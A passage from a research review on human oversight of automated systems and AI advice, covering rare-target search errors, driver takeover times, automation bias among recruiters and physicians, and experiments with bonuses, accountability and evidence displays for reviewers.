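A searcher who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore miss 17 of the 20 targets. Keeping the original threshold would make sense only if a miss mattered 49 times as much as a false alarm. Laboratory volunteers are usually penalised no more for a miss than for a false alarm, so part of the effect may reflect the task's rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) supports this interpretation. Its participants detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

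Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling searchers after every trial whether they were right made the criterion shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. In recent experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the bias appeared only when people received feedback. Few operators learn at once whether each decision was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem. Small studies also tended to report the largest shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments used targets in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, and few went below 1 per cent, where many reliable machines operate.

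Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, dispute the standard account. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People made more mistakes when their minds had wandered. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding the rarity of targets barely improved its predictions. The researchers concluded that rarity causes misses mainly by letting the mind wander, though it probably has some direct effect too.

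Two results fit this explanation poorly. If rare targets bore people, the group that searched for them should have reported more mind wandering throughout. They did so on displays that contained a target, but not clearly on the empty displays, which made up nine-tenths of what they saw. Spotting a T may have made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating. Mind wandering also raised both false alarms and misses, which would appear as a loss of sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss. The criterion account therefore has more support, although both processes could operate together. The difference matters to a deployer because breaks can reduce mind wandering but won't change a threshold that suits the searcher's incentives.

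Training does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in the session where half the cases were positive. The cancers were the same in both settings, so harder cases cannot explain the gap. However, clinical work differs from a test session in other ways, such as interruptions, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

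The effect is also hard to fix. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe's team tried seven changes to the task, including making two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was adding short bursts, with common targets and feedback, between long stretches without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

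### How long a takeover takes

The main difficulty in a takeover is time. Researchers generally measure *takeover time* from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in simulated non-emergency situations. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the system asked them to resume control. Drivers who had been reading took longer to resume control, and their times varied more. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the full range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, at a simulated 70 mph.

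Larger reviews show a similar spread. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Some drivers are much slower than the rest, which raises the mean above the median. In studies that gave both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12 per cent higher, which suggests a typical median of roughly 2.4 seconds.

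A car at 110 km/h travels 30.6 metres per second. It would cover 58 metres during the fastest of Eriksson and Stanton's takeovers, about 74 metres during a median one, and 785 metres during the slowest. In the slowest case, the automation was still driving and the driver had no reason to hurry. Even so, a system designed around the median time would give half of all drivers too little time.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds available, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A slow takeover may therefore be a choice, and Zhang and colleagues called for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. They found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they had already taken over once in the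 same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a visual signal. Handheld devices and visual tasks slowed drivers down. Age had no consistent effect.

In a newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis disagree about urgency. They found that urgent requests were associated with takeover times 37 per cent longer. The earlier finding is probably more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues could compare urgent and less urgent conditions within the same experiments as well as across different ones. Sekadakis and Yannis also found that faster takeovers went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. A fast takeover is clearly not always a good one, though dangerous situations may cause both the speed and the roughness.

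Takeover times measured in simulators may not apply to real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, less than half the average in simulator studies. They also warn against simply giving all drivers more time, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

### Why control returns before understanding

A driver can take the wheel without knowing what the traffic is doing. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway. The table shows how long it took for 90 per cent of highly distracted drivers to react, and how far a car would travel in that time at 110 km/h.

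| Driver's reaction | Time after the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road | 3–4 seconds | 92–122 metres |
| Has hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 183–214 metres |
| Switches off the automation | 7–8 seconds | 214–244 metres |
| Has looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 367–458 metres |

Many of these drivers were in sole control of the car for several seconds before they checked their speed or what was behind them. Grasping the wheel is a practised, almost reflexive movement, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time it takes hardly varies between situations. Understanding the traffic requires looking in several directions and glancing more than once to judge how fast the gaps between vehicles are changing. Even the drivers whom Kuehn and colleagues told to monitor the automation reacted later than people who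 had been driving manually.

A driver who glances at a mirror has only started looking for information, so full understanding may take longer than 15 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot allows ten seconds, which would have been long enough for most of these distracted drivers to take control but too short for many of them to check their surroundings first.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

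Drivers can also fail to act on something they are looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Of the 76 drivers in two of these experiments, 21 (28 per cent) crashed into an obstacle while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe what happened to those 76 drivers. Each supervised a Volvo for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation, which a safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate, appeared to drive perfectly. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car about 60 metres away, or 3 seconds at that speed. Drivers could have glimpsed the object earlier, 11 seconds before reaching it. The Volvo neither braked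 nor gave a warning.

The researchers had told all the drivers to intervene whenever necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane, and had given 60 of them detailed classroom training. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. Some of the drivers who didn't have to do so crashed before touching the wheel.

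Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had been correctly informed of its limits, but half an hour of flawless driving seems to have outweighed that information. All of them reported high trust in the automation, but they gave that rating after the crash, which may have influenced their answers. Drivers who looked at the obstacle in the last few seconds had not necessarily been attentive throughout, since 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

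People may have been slower to intervene than they would be on a public road because they were on a closed track with a soft obstacle and a safety driver on board. But they had no incentive to let the car crash, and they had a clear view and had been told to act. Systems that monitor drivers' eyes and hands, covered in a later section, would have detected little wrong with many of them at the moment of impact.

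Even drivers who do react may not be able to recover. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 simulator study of 32 people, the automation reached its limit in a bend and every driver ended up in the oncoming lane. In another scenario, the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not, although half the group had been given an explanation like those in car manuals.

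## Experiments with professionals who review AI advice

Recruiters and doctors know more about their work than laboratory volunteers do, so they might catch errors that volunteers would miss. Organizations that have professionals review AI advice count on this. But a brief on diagnostic safety from AHRQ, the United States government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

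### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua looked for the loss of effort that Athey and colleagues had predicted. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 CVs for a software engineering job and decide whether to invite each applicant to an interview. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or nearly 100 per cent of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

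Recruiters practiced on the first 12 CVs and got feedback after each decision. The results below come from the other 32 CVs and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The results are approximate because Dell'Acqua adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Share of recommendations followed | Time per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
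| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concluded that a good AI makes recruiters "fall asleep", and that a firm may therefore get better decisions with a worse one. The evidence that the worse AI improved decisions is weak. Recruiters' accuracy differed by one percentage point between the two imperfect AIs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap approached statistical significance only on a 10-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

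Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each CV as those with no AI, while those with the 75 per cent AI spent ten seconds longer. These timings don't show recruiters making less effort when they had AI advice. The weaker AI seems to have made them work harder, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice against their own judgement.

A recruiter who really had fallen asleep, and accepted everything the 85 per cent AI recommended, would have been right 85 per cent of the time. The actual recruiters managed 74 per cent, so their wrong overrides must have outnumbered their right ones by about 11 in every 100 CVs. With the nearly perfect AI they lost about 15 in every 100 this way, although the instructions had told them that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With the 75 per cent AI, right and wrong overrides roughly cancelled out. (The 53 per cent in the table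 is puzzling, since a recruiter who ignored that AI completely would have matched about 61 per cent of its recommendations by chance.)

Experience made recruiters less reliant on the AI, which both helped and hurt them. Those who said they had considerable experience gained 3.1 percentage points from the AI that was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 0.4 for the others. They gained less than the others from the nearly perfect AI, 10.9 points compared with 16.8, because they overrode it more often. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

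The experiment's main limitation is its measure of a good candidate. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, and counted a decision as correct if it matched the person's score. This gave him a right answer to compare decisions with, which studies of hiring usually lack. But recruiters had to ignore everything else they normally look for and guess at mathematical ability from a short list of qualifications. Software engineers had developed the AIs on data from the same survey, so the recruiters had little information that the AIs lacked. Such information is the usual reason for keeping a person involved.

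The experiment dates from 2022, and its AIs gave recommendations without reasons. Language models can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and later experiments have tested whether physicians notice the error.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside other resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

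Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If these averages cover all six cases, and the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, the second group got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

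This may be an effect of ordinary misinformation rather than automation bias. Physicians might have reasoned just as badly if the errors had come from a colleague or a textbook. The trial can't rule this out, because every participant was offered advice from the same AI. It also had no group working without advice, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other physicians.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides some support for the misinformation explanation. The study gave physicians direct evidence that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, and then learned whether the patient recovered.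 The labels were meaningless, because the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20 to 70 per cent for everyone.

Physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. The physicians' own treatment decisions had helped to hide the AI's error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 highly sensitive patients would recover but only 14 of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries without accounting for who got the drug would think that the AI had been right.

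In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct answer was zero.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels that they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. Physicians' attitudes to AI made no clear difference. People may therefore trust any official-looking classification, in which case warning them about AI would help little. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

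Advice that shows its reasoning may be easier to check. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4 with its errors left in. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw a single answer or a list of five possibilities. But a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can also mislead. A later section covers other remedies tested on physicians.

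### What short, paid tasks can show about daily work

Qazi et al. and Dell'Acqua each assigned the quality of the advice at random, so they can attribute differences in accuracy to the advice rather than to the people who received it. Both found that trained people sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, even when nobody gains from the mistake. These results are a poor guide to how often this happens at work.

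The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than in most working systems. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who received flawed advice, as were 15 to 25 per cent for recruiters with an imperfect AI. The experiments on rare targets suggest that professionals would miss a larger share of errors if they met one only every few weeks. But a physician in a clinic, unlike someone reading a written case, can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague.

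An experiment that lasts about an hour also can't show whether skills fade or how trust develops over months, and it doesn't recreate the pressures of a job. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment earned more for being accurate, and they had no manager who would complain if they overrode the AI too often.

### The argument for removing the reviewer

If professionals both miss the AI's errors and reject its correct answers, it might be better to leave them out. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued this in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects it is likely to make the results worse. They expect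 autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

Two of the four have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The physician and commentator Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Prasad also accepts that physicians could make outcomes worse by overriding AI.

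Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved results. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not beat the better of the two. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern, since those advised by an AI that was clearly better than they were did worse than the AI alone in both such groups.

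*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is a widely cited example. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 76 per cent for physicians who used it. The physicians had to prompt GPT-4 themselves, and some may never have got its best answer, so the gap does not necessarily come from physicians overriding its advice.

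Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons why physicians would be poor reviewers. People, especially experts, often distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel added that when an AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a physician's correction is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one.

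### How physicians replied

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop because practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. This may well be true, but it does not show that physicians should have the power to overrule an AI's diagnosis. A physician could leave the diagnosis unchanged and still explain it to the patient and help them choose a treatment.

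Other replies challenge the evidence. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies that compared physicians with AI, and notes that most used simulated cases or tidy written summaries. Some newer work uses real records. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the triage notes from 76 real emergency cases. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two attending physicians. This supports the claim that AI can beat physicians, but the study did not test physicians reviewing the AI's answers.

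Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often do better than physicians when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. He doubted that AI could collect those facts from patients as well as physicians can, and pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms and sometimes toned them down. Wachter now expects AI to solve this problem eventually, but still thinks that Emanuel and Baker-Butler undervalue what else physicians do for patients.

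Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patients, and their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is closer to a working backstop than any of the written cases, though the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. The study also compared the quality of recommendations rather than patients' health.

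In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a physician at the same university as Wachter, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial provides little evidence about AI acting alone. But it does show that better scores on clinical tasks need not make patients healthier.

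### When overrides help and when they do harm

Even if AI alone is more accurate than a physician alone, it does not follow that the physician's corrections make it worse. A reviewer improves accuracy whenever right overrides outnumber wrong ones, which means that

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden.

This formula does not include the physician's accuracy when working alone. A physician who is usually worse than the AI can still improve its results by recognising a few of its mistakes and leaving its other advice unchanged.

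Suppose a physician catches half of the AI's errors and overrides 2 per cent of its correct answers. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases.

| AI's error rate | Errors without the physician | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors with the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 |

This physician reduces the number of errors when the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, but increases it when the AI is wrong in fewer than about 3.8 per cent. At the 99.9 per cent accuracy in Emanuel's example, the physician's review leads to about twenty times as many errors as the AI would make alone.

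That calculation assumes that the physician keeps overriding 2 per cent of correct answers however good the AI becomes. If that share falls to 0.02 per cent, the physician adds only 2 errors at 99.9 per cent accuracy and still catches 5, leaving 7 errors where the AI alone would make 10. The experiments on rare targets showed that people do become more reluctant to report a problem when problems are rare, but they then catch fewer real ones too. A reviewer who overrode the AI only when it was more likely to be wrong than right would never lower its accuracy on average.

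Emanuel's conclusion therefore depends on physicians overriding a very accurate AI more often than they should, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. The physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues and by Vinas and colleagues instead accepted too much of the AI's advice, and a reviewer who accepts all of it neither catches nor adds errors.

The result also depends on what the reviewer knows. Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine to chess, in which computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017. A chess program has complete information about the board, while a physician may notice something about a patient that the AI was not given. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. In a radiology study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*,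 GPT-5 was right in 76 per cent of cases when it worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images. GPT-4o, an older model, was right in only 27 per cent when it read the images itself. Both the model and the input changed, but part of GPT-5's accuracy came from radiologists who had already picked out the important findings.

A simple count of errors also treats them all as equally serious. When the AI errs in 1 per cent of cases, the physician in the table catches 50 errors and adds 198 by wrongly overriding the AI. If a missed error means an untreated cancer and a wrong override means an unnecessary scan, the physician may still be worth keeping. The review does more good than harm if each error caught would have done at least four times as much damage as a wrong override.

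## Experiments that change reviewers' pay, accountability or procedure

A deployer that keeps its reviewers will want them to catch more of the AI's errors without overriding more of its correct answers. Researchers have tested ways to achieve this by randomly assigning some reviewers to receive a bonus, be held accountable in a new way, or see the AI's advice in a different way. Many of these experiments report only overall accuracy, which can stay the same when reviewers catch more errors if they also override more correct answers.

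### Bonuses for accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI. They asked crowdworkers to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web and judged each one. The bonus experiment focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence, and it was right about only 60.5 per cent of them. Some crowdworkers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct.

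The bonus did not reliably raise accuracy. Raters who had no help from the fact-checker scored 67.3 per cent without the bonus and 68.9 per cent with it. Those who saw the fact-checker's evidence but not its verdict scored 73.3 per cent without the bonus and 72.4 per cent with it. Raters spent longer on each sentence when they could earn a bonus, so they were probably trying harder.

The extra effort may have helped unaided raters with the hardest sentences. Their accuracy on sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong rose from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. The bonus did not stop raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict from following its mistakes.

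*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also found no benefit from a bonus, in a larger experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked whether an AI had copied the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports, though the researchers had actually written the AI's answers. Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10 per cent would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The offer made no meaningful difference to how many errors they caught or how many correct figures they rejected.

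The bonus was a weak incentive, worth 7.5p per person on average and nothing to anyone who did not expect to finish in the top tenth. Jain and colleagues offered much more, but raters averaged less than 70 per cent on the difficult sentences, so some may have thought they could not reach 80 per cent.

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got the opposite result. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and relied less on its wrong answers when a correct solution earned a larger bonus. They also used the AI's explanations more when the task was hard to do alone, and less when the explanations were hard to understand. Vasconcelos et al. concluded that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, as the break-even rule for checking predicts.

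These findings may differ because more effort exposes some errors but not others. Anyone who traces a path through a maze can see whether it reaches the exit. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82 per cent of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, and about 77 per cent of those in which it had copied a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus can persuade people to recheck a table, but they would still need to know those rules to catch the last kind of error.

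The frequency of errors matters too. The AI was wrong on about 40 per cent of Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences and on four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored. If the AI errs 40 per cent of the time and a check catches 80 per cent of errors, checking is worthwhile once a missed error is a little over three times as bad for the reviewer as the effort of checking. Many participants probably had that much reason to check already, if only because they wanted to do the job well. None of these experiments tested seeded errors, or a bonus at the very low error rates where the human-AI contracting paradox arises.

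### What reviewers have to answer for

A deployer can require reviewers to justify their work instead of paying them for accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, missing fewer of the events the aid failed to report and following its wrong advice less often. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have this benefit. An employer that holds reviewers accountable only for how many cases they clear should therefore not expect them to catch more errors.

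The effect of accountability also depends on who reviewers answer to. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their decision process to someone who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. When people know what the other person wants to hear, they tend to move towards that view. If reviewers know that their manager dislikes overrides, requiring them to justify each decision could therefore make them approve more errors.

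Lerner and Tetlock distinguish accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome, which is especially relevant when people review the work of reliable machines. When errors are rare, careful and careless reviewers get nearly the same outcomes, but a manager who asks which documents they opened can tell them apart after a few cases. However, reviewers can open documents without reading them properly, like the operators Bainbridge described who wrote down readings without taking them in.

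People may also feel less accountable if the system leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, they had seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions or reject them all. A support system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The system left the correct action available in every emergency except the last, when every action led to a crash.

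Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the outcome than the other groups did, and felt they had less understanding and influence. They did not compensate by holding the system's developer more responsible. Having two options instead of six made no clear difference, so designers can apparently remove many bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility. But only the participants with a single option made better decisions than the rest, and they did so by accepting the system's choice.

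An operator at an approval gate is in much the same position as the participants who were given one option and could only accept or reject it. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. They had little reason to do so, because rejection could not resolve the emergency and the system was right nine times out of ten. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who feel less responsible also catch fewer errors.

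### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. Making them commit to their own answer beforehand is one form of "cognitive forcing", a group of techniques meant to make people think a case through for themselves. Earlier work cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance on the AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea on 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.

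The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier testing. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90 per cent for the first ten recordings, then fell to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent in later blocks. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so accuracy there is the same as the catch rate, which was 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52.1 per cent for those who judged first. Judging first clearly did not provide the expected benefit, but it may not have done any harm, because scores varied so widely within these groups of 24 that the gap could be due to chance.

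The initial answers of the group that judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they had not become worse at recognising heartbeats, and fatigue is an unlikely explanation. They were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they remembered the 96 per cent figure and blamed themselves for the disagreements. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked whether anything had changed.

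A real AI is unlikely to go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a physician in a clinic could examine the patient. Judging first might still be worth the extra time if it stops reviewers' skills from fading, but a single session could not test this. A deployer could also compare reviewers' first judgements with the AI's answers. In this experiment, that comparison would have shown disagreements becoming more common, even though most participants did not notice the AI's decline.

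### Showing evidence and warnings

Another approach is to change what the reviewer sees. Besides testing bonuses, Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters nine versions of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Accuracy rose reliably, from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent, only with the version that showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict.

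When raters saw the reasoning and verdict as well, they did better on sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. With the evidence alone, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on the sentences it had judged correctly. On those it had got wrong, accuracy went from 61.5 to 64.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Showing only the evidence therefore avoided misleading raters but did not clearly help them where the fact-checker was wrong.

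By a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate on their own with practice, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. A deployer that tests a display on new staff may therefore get a different result a few months later.

Another approach is to warn reviewers which answers to doubt, for example by showing how certain the AI is. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that showed clinicians this information. In one, it improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty. Reported certainty is least useful as a warning when the AI is wrong but highly certain.

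Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking other AIs. Their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had a similar design.

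In the new trial, physicians in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark. For this group, each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

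This is the most encouraging result for professional reviewers, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which helped. The light probably did more, since it pointed to particular cases, but it was itself a second check by machines. It would be less useful against errors all the models share, and other models may spot errors planted by researchers more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself.

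### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

Reviewers may do more good if they see fewer cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* contains the most thorough test of this idea. Agarwal and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were actually true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate assessments improved their chance of winning a further $20.

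The researchers first measured how 1,501 people performed at each level of AI confidence, and used the results to predict the best way to divide the work. Participants did better than the AI when it put the probability between about 33 and 69 per cent. Outside that range, they would have done better by accepting its answer. The researchers then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, each of whom worked under all five.

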